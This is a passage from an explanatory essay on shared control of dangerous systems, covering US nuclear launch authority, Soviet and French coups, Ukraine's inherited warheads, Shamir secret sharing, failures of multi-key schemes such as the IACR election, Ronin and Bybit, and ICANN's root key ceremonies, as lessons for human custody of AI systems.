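Opponents object first to the delay. Whitlark argues that one person can act faster and more secretly than the 535 members of Congress, and that even two extra officials would complicate a launch. Betts and Waxman reply that their requirement would not apply under enemy attack. This answers the objection when missiles are already on their way, but somebody would have to decide whether the exemption applied. Knight-Boyle warns that a dispute over this could confuse the chain of command. A president who wanted to avoid the requirement could also claim that an attack had begun. The hardest case is probably an enemy who seems about to launch, because people might die if the president waits, and the evidence might be wrong.

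The deterrence objection is stronger against the Markey-Lieu bill. The United States has promised to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and has never ruled out using them first. Whitlark doubts that any president could get authorisation from today's divided Congress, even with unlimited time. Enemies might take the promise less seriously, and allies might consider building their own weapons. Betts and Waxman's plan would weaken deterrence less, since a president's own appointees would probably agree to a first strike if there were a reasonable case for it.

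In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair pointed out a weakness in the bill. A war could last for years before a president made an ill-conceived decision to use nuclear weapons, and a declaration passed at the start would do little to stop him. Blair added that some members of Congress were considering another proposal, which would require the attorney general to certify that a strike was proportionate and discriminate, and that no alternative would be enough.

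The constitutional dispute is over whether a first strike falls under Congress's sole power to declare war or the president's power as commander-in-chief. Markey and Lieu call it an obvious act of war, while their opponents see it as a decision about how to use the armed forces. Knight-Boyle adds that giving unelected officials a veto would be undemocratic. Betts and Waxman answer that certification helps ensure officers carry out the president's commands properly, and that Congress could require it without settling when he may act alone. Courts have generally avoided disputes over war powers, so it is hard to predict how they would rule.

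Whitlark would prefer Congress to discuss possible scenarios with defence and legal officials in peacetime. For an unfit president, she points to the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which allows the vice president and a majority of the cabinet to remove his powers. That could work if his condition became clear over days or weeks, but would be far too slow once he had picked up the telephone to give an order.

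### The position in 2026

The president still has sole authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in January, describes a command network of perhaps 250 separate systems that helps the president exercise that authority. The government is replacing many of these systems, but this does not add a second person to the decision.

Congress has shown little interest in change. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told reporters after the 2017 hearing that he did "not see a legislative solution today". Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that few members have signed on to the more recent bills and thinks the bills are unlikely to advance, although 61 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they were uncomfortable with sole authority. A president could adopt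 a certification rule without Congress, but the next president could cancel it.

The Congressional Research Service also lists a more modest bill, H.R. 8902, which is probably the newest of the group, judging by its number. It would require the defence secretary to inform Congress before carrying out a presidential order for nuclear use if Congress had not declared war. Members could then object, but the bill's title mentions only notice, not any power to stop the launch.

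## Nuclear control during coups and state collapse

Authentication works only while everyone agrees who is entitled to give the order. A crew can check that a message came through the president's command system, but the check is of little use if plotters have confined the president to his holiday home, or if the state he led no longer exists. Both happened in the Soviet Union between August and December 1991, when it had some 30,000 nuclear warheads, according to Pifer and Budjeryn (2025).

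### Three briefcases

The Soviet president had a portable terminal, code-named Cheget, in a briefcase that officers carried wherever he went. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had one too. Nikolai Sokov explains in Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013) that the president's terminal had priority. The president could use it to raise the alert level and, once the early-warning system registered an American attack, to order a launch in response. The other two terminals normally let their holders only confer with the president and advise him.

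The briefcase carried an authorisation, which the military had to turn into an order. Bruce Blair's account, cited in the same book, divides the process into two commands. The president, the minister and the chief of the General Staff were meant to form a "permission command" together. The General Staff then issued a "direct command" to the forces, with the agreement of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles. The generals had the technical ability to issue the direct command without permission.

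### Gorbachev at Foros

In August 1991 President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea. A group that included his vice-president, prime minister, defence minister and KGB chairman wanted to stop him signing a new treaty between the Soviet republics. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates testimony that the officers responsible for the president's terminal later gave to prosecutors.

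Nine of these officers had come to Crimea, working in watches of three in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from Gorbachev's house. They took orders only from the president, but the KGB guarded the grounds and decided who could enter or leave. At 16:32 on 18 August, every line in their rooms went dead except a radio telephone to the local exchange. Staff there told them there had been a breakdown, and soon stopped answering.

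General Valentin Varennikov, a plotter who commanded the ground forces, told the senior officer on watch that the lines were supposed to be off. He said that this would last 24 hours and that the president knew. When the officer asked a KGB general what was happening, the general told him that it was none of his business and to keep working.

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the unit, heard from his duty officer that a rock slide had damaged the cable. He had already heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken power, so he doubted this explanation. His superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its crew back to Moscow, but Boldyrev could not reach the crew by telephone until a deputy of the KGB chairman gave permission. That evening the crew flew to Moscow in the president's aircraft with the terminal, whose memory someone had erased. Gorbachev regained control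 about 73 hours after losing it.

Gorbachev remained the lawful president throughout, but he lost the device that went with his office without anyone having to break a code. The KGB held none of the three briefcases, but it ran the president's telephones and bodyguard, which was enough to take the device from him. Tsypkin blames politics more than technology, because the General Staff's officers gave way to the KGB out of a decades-old fear. A court with a key to a government's enforcement AI would be exposed in the same way if the interior ministry ran the network that carried the court's consent.

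### Could the plotters have ordered a launch?

Sokov thinks the plotters gained full access to the command system. On his account, the power to authorise a launch passed to the next level if the system was already on heightened alert and the president's terminal had been out of contact for an extended period. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, was one of the plotters, and the forces went on alert on the morning of 19 August. Sokov concludes that Yazov or the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, could have ordered a launch if the early-warning system had reported an attack. He leaves open whether they could have done so without such a report.

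Tsypkin reports the opposite, that operators in Moscow deactivated the other two terminals once Gorbachev's had disappeared. Under the succession rules, the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, should have received a backup briefcase, but there is no evidence that he did. Boldyrev told the prosecutors that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system.

Boldyrev's testimony is hard to dismiss because he knew the equipment, but he was also explaining to prosecutors why he had helped to remove it. Sokov relies partly on inference. He takes the alert as a sign that one of the two remaining briefcases was in use, but the General Staff may have been able to order an alert through its ordinary channels. It is also uncertain where the briefcases were. The book cites one account in which the plotters held all three at some point and another in which Yazov lost his in the confusion.

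The dispute may matter less than it seems, because both men's evidence is consistent with the military being able to act without the president. Tsypkin cites Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the Soviet defence industry, as saying that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without presidential authorisation. According to The Moscow Times, Valentin Stepankov, one of the prosecutors, went further and concluded that the top generals of the army and the KGB had always held control, and that the briefcase was inessential. If he was right, taking Gorbachev's briefcase mainly removed a person who might have objected.

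It is also unclear how many of the other two briefcases belonged to plotters. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev among the coup's supporters. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported the same on 22 August but printed a correction the next day.

The two accounts describe opposite defaults, and each has a weakness. If the system shuts down when the president falls silent, anyone who kills or isolates him can disable it, a weakness Britain avoided by not putting coded locks on its submarine missiles. If authority instead passes to his subordinates, they can gain it by cutting his telephone line, because the equipment cannot distinguish a dead president from an isolated one. Designers of a lock on enforcement AI would face the same choice in deciding whether the remaining keyholders could act when one of them could not be reached.

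### Would the commanders have obeyed?

A launch also needed people below the General Staff to carry it out. The commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force did not support the coup. According to sources Tsypkin considers well informed, the three commanders agreed to keep the plotters from sending commands to the strategic forces. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the air force commander, openly refused to follow the Emergency Committee's orders.

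His refusal had little effect at one base during the alert of 19 August. A navigator told Sokov that at seven that morning, Moscow time, his air force regiment near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, went on high alert. Personnel from the defence ministry department that stored the warheads loaded nuclear weapons onto the aircraft, for the first time the navigator could remember. The crews received separate envelopes containing arming codes and targets, and had to be able to take off within an hour of an order. An hour later, the regiment relaxed that limit to four hours. A submarine commander said separately that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines had also gone on alert.

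The only source for the Khabarovsk story is one unnamed witness. If it is accurate, an order from Moscow bypassed the service commander, and within hours aircrews thousands of miles away had both bombs and codes. What those crews could physically do would not have depended on whether the defence minister's briefcase was switched on.

The crews might still have refused to bomb anyone. Airmen routinely load bombs on orders that look legitimate, and they can unload them again. An order to drop a bomb, with no sign of war and a government of doubtful legitimacy in Moscow, would have given the crews and every officer above them a much stronger reason to hesitate. The plotters never gave such an order and had no evident reason to. Sokov thinks they wanted to warn the West to stay out. The coup therefore shows that officers obeyed an alert, but not whether they would have obeyed an order to launch.

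On 2 September, after the coup had collapsed, the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about nuclear control during his detention and, according to the National Security Archive (2021), was not reassured. Russia's leaders responded by changing the arrangements around the briefcase. They moved the leaders' bodyguards, and then government communications, from the KGB to the president's control. As far as is publicly known, they left the command system as it was. The reform protected the president from the security service but not from his own guards. In November 1995, when President Boris Yeltsin had a heart attack, his chief of security reportedly took the briefcase from him and said, "Whoever has the button has the power."

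### Ukraine: warheads without codes

The Soviet government had begun moving its smaller nuclear weapons out of the outlying republics before the coup. In January 1990, during violent unrest in Azerbaijan, a crowd blocked a runway near Baku to stop bombers from leaving with nuclear weapons on board, while trucks of armed men approached. According to a participant whom Sokov interviewed, the commander had his aircraft's cannon fired into the concrete in front of the people until the crowd scattered, and the bombers took off. By the spring of 1991, the withdrawal that followed had probably removed the smaller weapons from every republic except Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

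By that autumn it was too late to remove the rest. Soviet foreign ministry experts doubted that Ukraine or Kazakhstan would give up the weapons. When the union dissolved in December, a large part of the Soviet long-range arsenal was in Ukraine. Time magazine reported 1,650 warheads there. The 130 six-warhead missiles and 46 ten-warhead missiles it listed would account for 1,240 of them, and most of the others were bomber weapons.

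Moscow kept the codes and the authority to launch. Ukraine's parliament had declared in October 1991 that the nuclear weapons on its territory were there only temporarily, but that Ukraine wanted control over their "nonuse". In effect, it claimed a veto over Russian launches from Ukraine, which is a much smaller demand than the ability to fire the missiles itself.

Ukraine gained much of its practical control through the loyalty of the people who handled the weapons. In February 1992 General Mikhail Bashkirov, who commanded a heavy bomber division at Uzin, refused an order to move the bombers to Russia, and about half of the division's officers swore allegiance to Ukraine. In April President Leonid Kravchuk put all strategic forces in the country under his defence ministry's administrative command, and by the end of the month officers in the other units had taken the oath. The staff of two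 warhead stores at air bases took it in May. Before the staff changed sides, the Moscow department responsible for the warheads had the targeting data removed from the cruise missile warheads.

In Sokov's view, Ukraine was by then a nuclear state in all but name, lacking only the codes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says Ukraine never had a nuclear arsenal, because the weapons stayed under Moscow's command and Ukraine could not use them. Both accounts describe the same divided control, but each stresses a different side's share. Ukraine's share was the more useful one for a veto, because if Moscow needed the missile crews' cooperation to launch, crews loyal to Kyiv could withhold it without knowing any code.

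Estimates of how quickly Ukraine could have gone further vary widely, mainly because they answer different questions:

- Experts in the Russian rocket forces thought that Ukraine could take operational control in nine months, according to Sokov.
- Russian officers told Time that Ukraine would need six months to a year to work out the codes.
- A 1990s estimate quoted by the Kyiv Independent gave five to seven years for Ukraine to restore its nuclear potential.

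The first two concern the use of weapons already in the country, and the third concerns a lasting nuclear force. The Russian officers, who said that Ukraine was making every effort to break the codes, also had an interest in alarming Washington. Time wrote that there was little doubt Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power, but by 1994 Ukraine had agreed to give the weapons up. Even so, no estimate described the codes as a permanent barrier, because Ukraine had its own weapons engineers, who could work without interruption.

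Ukraine's military planners had already found obstacles besides the codes. A study in late 1991 concluded that Ukraine could in principle take control of the weapons, but that the missiles had too long a range to hit anything nearer than the Urals, so they could not threaten Moscow. The existing targets were all in the United States, and changing the targets would have required taking over the entire command system. Ukraine would also have had to maintain the missiles and eventually build new warheads. The study advised against trying to take control.

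Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of Ukraine's disarmament, says in the Forum for Ukrainian Studies' *Interview with Mariana Budjeryn* that the country gave up a nuclear option, not a working deterrent. The option still had value in negotiations. In exchange for it, Ukraine received economic assistance, compensation for the nuclear material in the warheads, and the security assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain signed in Budapest in 1994. Ukraine had bargaining power while it held the warheads, but it had no comparable leverage over Russia once they were gone.

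### The French test of April 1961

France faced a similar but much smaller problem in Algeria, which it then ruled. On the night of 21 April 1961, four generals seized Algiers to prevent President Charles de Gaulle from granting the territory independence. France had a nuclear device at Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara, for a planned test. The device exploded on the morning of 25 April, a few hours after the generals had given up.

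Many writers have repeated the claim that France detonated the device to keep it out of rebel hands. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher, talked to former French officials and concluded in 2008 that the story was false. According to RAND (2013), however, he returned in his 2013 book to the question of whether Paris had held the test early for this reason. Bruno Tertrais's chapter in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* gives the most detailed reconstruction and does not fully support either version.

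The test had been in preparation for months. By the eve of the coup it was planned for 1 May, because the device needed more work. Paris brought the date forward once the coup had begun. Three men who worked with de Gaulle later said he wanted to show who was in charge. Tertrais finds this convincing, since a president who feared the device's capture would presumably have ordered it destroyed at once. But fear of capture did play a part at the site, where some soldiers openly sympathised with the rebels and the civilian scientists urged the commander to hurry. One engineer drove the core of the device to the test tower in his own small Citroën while a heavily guarded convoy left without it.

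Paris told the commander, General Jean Thiry, to go ahead, but General Maurice Challe, the leader of the revolt, telephoned and asked him to keep the bomb, because "it will always be useful". Challe was a fellow air force general whom Thiry knew well. Authentication could not have helped, because Thiry knew who was speaking on each side and had to decide which of them to obey. He seems to have hesitated for about a day, perhaps using a bad wind forecast as an excuse, and then went ahead in poor weather. The explosion was far weaker than planned.

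The rebels probably could not have used the device as a weapon, because it was built for a fixed test tower, but they could have used it to bargain with Paris or to show that they were in control. Tertrais adds that their best way to get it was to win the coup, after which the site's garrison would have answered to them. A code that belongs to an office has the same weakness. It may keep plotters out during a coup, but the staff may hand it over if the coup succeeds.

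### Incirlik in July 2016

The United States had about 50 B61 nuclear bombs at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, when part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government on 15 July 2016. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) cites unofficial reports for this figure. A Turkish tanker aircraft took off from the base to refuel the fighters that bombed parliament. The base's Turkish commander then walked across the tarmac to ask the Americans for asylum, according to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016), a Military.com article based on Washington Post interviews. The Americans refused, and the Turkish authorities later arrested him. *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reported that they also arrested his subordinates, leaving junior officers in charge of the Turkish side.

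None of these accounts describes an attempt to reach the bombs. Anyone who tried would have faced much more than the lone sentry of 1960. According to Roth's *Nuclear Security in Turkey*, the bombs were in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, within a perimeter guarded by American forces. They probably also had modern coded locks, if Elliott's description of American bombs for fighter aircraft still applied. Rebels might have overrun the base without gaining a usable weapon, so the United States had come much closer to Wiesner's fourth objective, protection against an organised group that seizes a weapon by force.

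Locks and vaults offered less protection against the Turkish government, which owned the land. Turkey cut off the base's electricity for nearly a week, and American commanders ordered their 3,000 personnel to stay inside the gates. If Turkey had decided to keep the bombs, the codes would have prevented immediate use, but the Americans would have had to fly the weapons out through Turkish airspace or hold the vaults until the two governments reached an agreement. The dispute never went that far, and Turkish officials assured the United States that it would keep its access to the base, but that access still depended on the Turkish government.

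## Split cryptographic keys and what has gone wrong with them

Giving two people half each of a weapon's code, as American commanders could do, is a crude way to share a secret. Someone who learns half of a six-digit code has only 1,000 possibilities left to try instead of a million, and if either person dies or forgets their half, nobody can open the lock. Cryptographers found a better method in 1979. It can divide a key among five institutions, for example, so that any three can use it but any two learn nothing about it. It is an obvious tool for having several institutions control an AI system's weights or approve its updates. The mathematics is sound, but systems that split control in this way have failed because of how people held the keys and what they used them to approve.

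### Shamir's secret sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock documents in a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Any five scientists must lack the key to at least one lock, and each of the other six must have that key, so the cabinet needs a separate lock for every possible group of five.

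Shamir replaced the padlocks with points on a line or curve. It takes two points to determine a straight line, because countless lines pass through any single point. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. If three people each hold a different point elsewhere on the line, any two of them can combine their points to work out the secret, which gives a 2-of-3 threshold.

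The arithmetic is modular, which means that only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number counts. With 17 as the prime, 21 becomes 4 and −6 becomes 11. To share the secret 11 among three holders:

1. The person sharing the secret, known as the dealer, picks a slope at random from 0 to 16. Suppose it is 5. The line is f(x) = 11 + 5x.
2. The first holder receives f(1) = 16. The second receives f(2) = 21, which becomes 4, and the third receives f(3) = 26, which becomes 9.
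3. To recover the secret, the first two holders subtract their shares to find the slope: 4 − 16 = −12, which becomes 5. They then go back one step from x = 1 to x = 0, and 16 − 5 = 11.

The second and third holders would get the same answer. Their slope is 9 − 4 = 5, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives 4 − 10 = −6, which becomes 11.

The first holder alone knows only that f(1) = 16. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 16, and if it were 1, the slope would have to be 15. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 are still equally likely. A faster computer would not help, because the share contains no information about the secret. In ordinary arithmetic, by contrast, if the slope had to be a positive whole number, a share of 16 would reveal that the secret was below 16. Real systems use a far larger prime,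 since anyone could guess a secret with only 17 possible values.

For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds use more complicated curves.

The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new line through the same starting point. With a slope of 2, the new shares are 13, 15 and 0. A thief who stole the first holder's old share (16) and the second holder's new one (15) would calculate the wrong secret, 0. But two people who kept their old shares could still combine them to get the real secret, 11. Shamir notes that a departing executive's share is gone only if he makes it inaccessible even to himself, and nobody else can easily check that he has. If enough former keyholders might work together, the secret has to change.

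A threshold scheme can give some people more shares than others. Shamir describes a company where signing a cheque takes three shares. Each ordinary executive holds one share, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. A government could truthfully call that arrangement a threshold scheme, even though it gives one person sole authority, as the American president has over nuclear weapons.

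### Rebuilding a key, or never having one

In Shamir's example, company executives insert their cards into a device that rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device stores no secrets between uses, so anyone may inspect it. But the whole key exists inside it for a moment, and someone who had tampered with the device could copy the key and then sign cheques without the executives.

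Threshold signatures avoid this weakness. A digital signature is a number that only someone with a secret key can compute from a message and anyone can check with the matching public key. In a threshold signature scheme, each holder uses a share of the secret key to compute part of the signature, and a computer combines the parts, so the whole key never exists in one place.

The shares above illustrate the idea. For any straight line, the height at 0 is twice the height at 1 minus the height at 2. Suppose signing a message meant multiplying it by the secret, and the message is 6. The signature should be 6 × 11 = 66, which becomes 15. The first holder computes 6 × 2 × 16 = 192, which becomes 5. The second computes 6 × −4 = −24, which becomes 10. The two parts add up to 15, and neither holder has seen the other's share or calculated the secret. This toy version would be useless because anyone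 could divide the signature by the message to find the secret. Real schemes use operations that nobody knows how to reverse in a reasonable time.

The holders can create the key without a dealer. Each picks a random number and sends shares of it to the others, and everyone adds up the shares they receive. The key is the sum of the random numbers, and nobody knows that sum.

Threshold signatures suit decisions such as approving a new version of an AI system or authorising a grave action, but they do less to protect model weights. Holders can jointly decrypt a file without rebuilding the key, but the computer that runs the model will then have the decrypted weights, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. In many schemes, the signature also does not show which holders took part, so a court investigating an abuse would need a separate record of who consented.

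A simpler method, called multi-signature control, gives each holder a complete key and uses software to count the signatures. Cryptocurrency companies often use it. It leaves a clear record of which keys signed, but the rule for how many signatures are required is only as secure as the software that applies it.

### Misuse against deadlock

Shamir recognised that giving each member of a group a veto could paralyse it. Raising the threshold, the number of keyholders who must act together, makes misuse harder because more of them would have to be corrupt, but it also makes deadlock more likely because more of them must be available.

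Suppose there are five keyholders, and in a given year each has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when needed. These figures are invented for illustration. Under a 3-of-5 rule, misuse requires three, four or five corrupt holders, and the probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four holders out of five. Deadlock occurs when at least three holders are unavailable, so the same sum with 0.10 in place of 0.05 gives its probability, about 0.0086. The table shows every possible threshold. Its last column adds a 1 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, such as a coup, that captures all five holders at once.

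| Holders required | Misuse | Deadlock | Misuse with a 1% chance that one event captures everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.23 | 0.00001 | 0.23 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.023 | 0.0005 | 0.032 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0086 | 0.011 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.081 | 0.010 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.41 | 0.010 |

If the holders are independent, requiring all five makes misuse almost impossible but leaves a 41 per cent chance of deadlock. If they share even a small common risk, raising the threshold from three to five lowers the chance of misuse only from 1.1 per cent to 1.0 per cent, while making deadlock 48 times as likely. Sagan's warning about guards who fail together also applies to keyholders, and money for extra keyholders would be better spent on making the existing ones independent.

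The first two columns of probabilities assume that holders become corrupt independently of one another, and that their absences are independent too. The calculation also assumes that all the corrupt holders want the same thing, which exaggerates the danger of misuse if they belong to rival parties. It assumes that a corrupt holder signs when he shouldn't, although he might also refuse to sign when he should. If every corrupt holder refused, and none of them was among the 10 per cent already unavailable, the probability of deadlock under the 3-of-5 rule would rise from 0.0086 to about 0.027.

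### One lost key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for the people who design such schemes, held an election for three directors and four officers. Voting ran from 13 October to 14 November. According to the notice from IACR (2025), members voted through Helios, an electronic system that encrypts the ballots. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each with a private key, and all three had to contribute a calculation before anyone could read the result.

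One of the election's trustees, Moti Yung, lost his key. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association's explanation that this was "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and that it was now technically impossible to determine the result. The software had worked as designed. It prevented any two colluding trustees from decrypting the ballots, so the loss of one key left nobody able to recover the result. heise online's *WTF* observes that a group of cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

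The association cancelled the result and arranged a new election under a 2-of-3 rule. With the invented probabilities above, the new rule would cut the chance of deadlock from 27 per cent to 2.8 per cent. It would also raise the chance of misuse from about 0.01 per cent to 0.7 per cent, because any two trustees can now decrypt ballots that they are supposed to keep secret. That seems a sensible trade-off for a professional society, but it might be less sensible for a national election, where a government could put pressure on two trustees.

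NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election* reports that Yung resigned as a trustee, Michel Abdalla replaced him, and the new vote would run from 21 November to 20 December. Abdalla was the association's president, and his term was among those expiring. Nothing suggests he did anything improper, but a stricter body would not have let its sitting president hold one of the ballot keys.

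The mistake delayed the association by only about five weeks because its members could vote again. By contrast, losing the only key to an encrypted AI model could destroy a system that took months and a lot of money to train. The model's owner would therefore be tempted to keep a spare key or an unencrypted copy of the weights, which would undermine the lock.

### Nine keys and one company

The games company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain network for players of its game *Axie Infinity*. Players moved cryptocurrency in and out through a "bridge". Nine validators, which are computers that check transactions, each had their own key, and the bridge paid out a withdrawal once five of them had signed it.

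Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so someone who took over the company's systems should have been one signature short. A fifth validator belonged to Axie DAO, the game's community organisation. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) traces the loss of this separation to November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a huge number of users and asked Axie DAO for help. Axie DAO gave the company permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

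On 23 March 2022 attackers used the old permission to get the fifth signature. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, a later account of the theft, they had used a targeted deception to compromise one Sky Mavis employee, then worked their way to the company's validators. They took 173,600 ether, a cryptocurrency, and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

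If nine independent validators each had a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance of five or more being compromised would be about 1 in 30,000. In practice, compromising one company was enough, so at the same rate the chance was 1 in 20. A diagram of the system would still have shown nine validators, so an auditor would have found the problem only by asking what each organisation could sign, including under permissions that everyone thought had lapsed.

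Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company admitted that it had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. The threshold rule provided no warning either, because five signatures were enough even if the owners of the other four validators did not know about them. In a lock on enforcement AI, keyholders who were not asked to approve an action should at least be told about it promptly.

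Ronin had set the threshold at five because some validators fell behind the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. This made another theft harder, but if each of the nine validators were independently unavailable 10 per cent of the time, too few would be available to approve transactions 23 per cent of the time. Sky Mavis also blamed the small number of validators and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. The extra validators would help only if other organisations ran them and did not let Sky Mavis sign for them.

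### Signing what the screen shows

On 21 February 2025, Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost more than 1.4 billion dollars when the people entitled to approve a transfer approved it with their own keys. The theft did not depend on stealing keys or on one company secretly controlling several.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at 401,347 ether. The money was in a "cold" wallet, whose keys the owner keeps offline, and a transaction from it needed at least three signers. Bybit managed the approvals through Safe{Wallet}, a widely used outside service. The attackers changed what this service showed the signers.

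Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said shortly afterwards that the team had been making a routine transfer between its own wallets and that every signer had seen the correct address on the screen. But the data they signed replaced the software rules governing the wallet, which gave the attackers control of it.

A report by the security firm Sygnia, quoted in DL News's *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*, attributed the theft to malicious code from the infrastructure of Safe, the wallet supplier, and found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own infrastructure. Safe confirmed the findings. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), the attackers seem to have got in through the computer of one of Safe's developers. That developer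 held no key to Bybit's wallet and so could not have approved a transfer from it.

More signers would have made little difference if they had relied on the same display, because they would have seen the same correct address and had the same reason to approve. Bybit's signers held separate keys, but by the standard of the American two-person rule they did not count as a check on this transaction, because none of them could tell from the display that anything was wrong.

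The obvious remedy is for each signer to examine the data on a separate device with separate software. This works for a payment, which a trained person can read if the display is accurate. It is harder for an update to an AI model, which may consist of billions of numbers whose effect nobody can determine by reading the file. A judge asked to approve the update would have to rely on someone's description of it. The judge could use their own computer to check the file's digital fingerprint and confirm that an independent laboratory had tested that version. The judge would still need a reason to trust the laboratory, and the supplier should not choose it.

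### The internet's root key

The longest-running of these arrangements protects the domain name system, which turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use. Digital signatures let computers check that an address is genuine. These checks ultimately depend on a single root key, which ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, manages through its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI).

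IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to use the root key, and five of seven holders of Shamir-style shares to rebuild the separate key that protects its backups. (IANA is the name for the technical functions that ICANN performs here.) The higher threshold is for a disaster, when deadlock would be serious but the holders would probably have more time to gather. None of these people may be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that manages the keys at the next step. Once a year, the holders of recovery shares must prove they still have them. A similar check could have revealed a lost key before the IACR's members voted.

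In routine use, the root key is kept whole rather than split, inside tamper-resistant devices at secure sites in California and Virginia. The officers' smartcards switch a device on. The policy openly sets the PIN on every card to 11223344. This resembles the eight zeros of the Minuteman story, but it matters less because nobody relies on the PIN being secret. The cards stay in safe deposit boxes on site, and the officers hold the keys to the boxes. ICANN streams the ceremonies online and, as IANA's *DNSSEC Information* describes, publishes the scripts, logs and independent auditors' reports.

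In February 2020 an equipment fault blocked a ceremony in El Segundo, California. The day before, staff found that they could not open one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) states that the contents were not at risk. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) reports that ICANN considered moving the ceremony to its complete replica site in Virginia. After staff discussed the repair with the outside keyholders, a locksmith drilled the safe open, which took him two full working days, according to The Register (2020). ICANN postponed the ceremony by about three days.

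The delay did no harm because each ceremony prepares signatures months in advance. The locksmith's success also showed that ICANN, which owned the building, could open a safe without the usual mechanism if it had time and a drill. Part of the protection against ICANN was that drilling is slow and visible, much as the early locks on nuclear weapons relied on colleagues noticing someone trying codes.

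The pandemic was a harder test because it kept several keyholders away at once, while the calculation assumes that absences are independent. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes the arrangement for the April ceremony. Four of the outside keyholders sent their safe deposit keys to ICANN's staff, who would stand in for them. Three were enough to use the root key, so the staff could meet the threshold alone. The keyholders had agreed to this and the public could watch, but the ceremony lacked the independence that the policy required.

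Holding no ceremony would have been worse. Domain Incite (2020) explains that the signature checks would then have started to fail in July, and networks that relied on them might have lost access to many addresses. The system therefore stops by default, after a delay of some months. To gain more time, ICANN planned to produce nine months of signatures instead of three. The policy now allows this in an emergency if Verisign agrees and senior executives on both sides approve, and ICANN's side must keep the extra signatures locked away until closer to their dates. Like Eisenhower's advance authorisations to his commanders, signatures made early keep the system working when nobody can be reached, but they also weaken the keyholders' power to refuse later.

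Even in normal times, the officers have little power to block a signature. Any three of the seven can activate the key, so five would have to refuse. This suits the internet, where almost everyone wants the signing to go ahead. A court and a legislature that wanted to stop a government's AI system would need a threshold high enough that their refusal would block it, and they would have to keep their keys outside the government's own building.

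Replacing the root key is slow because computers around the world must be updated to trust the new one. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recount that the first replacement was planned for 2017 but happened a year later, after data suggested that some systems were not ready. The pandemic then disrupted a planned three-year cycle. ICANN created another key in 2023 but retired it because the manufacturer was ending support for the devices that held it. ICANN then changed supplier and created the present key in 2024.

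That key began signing on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, says that ICANN declared the change complete four days later and was assessing reports that it had affected some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

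## Two-person approval inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to require two approvals for some of their most sensitive operations. They generally seem to choose both approvers from their own staff, whereas ICANN relies on outside keyholders. These controls mainly protect a company against thieves and rogue employees. A government that wanted to split control of its enforcement AI would probably start with the same tools.

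### Two things to protect

A lock on the model weights would not have protected the tax authority's standing instructions, and the two need different kinds of protection.

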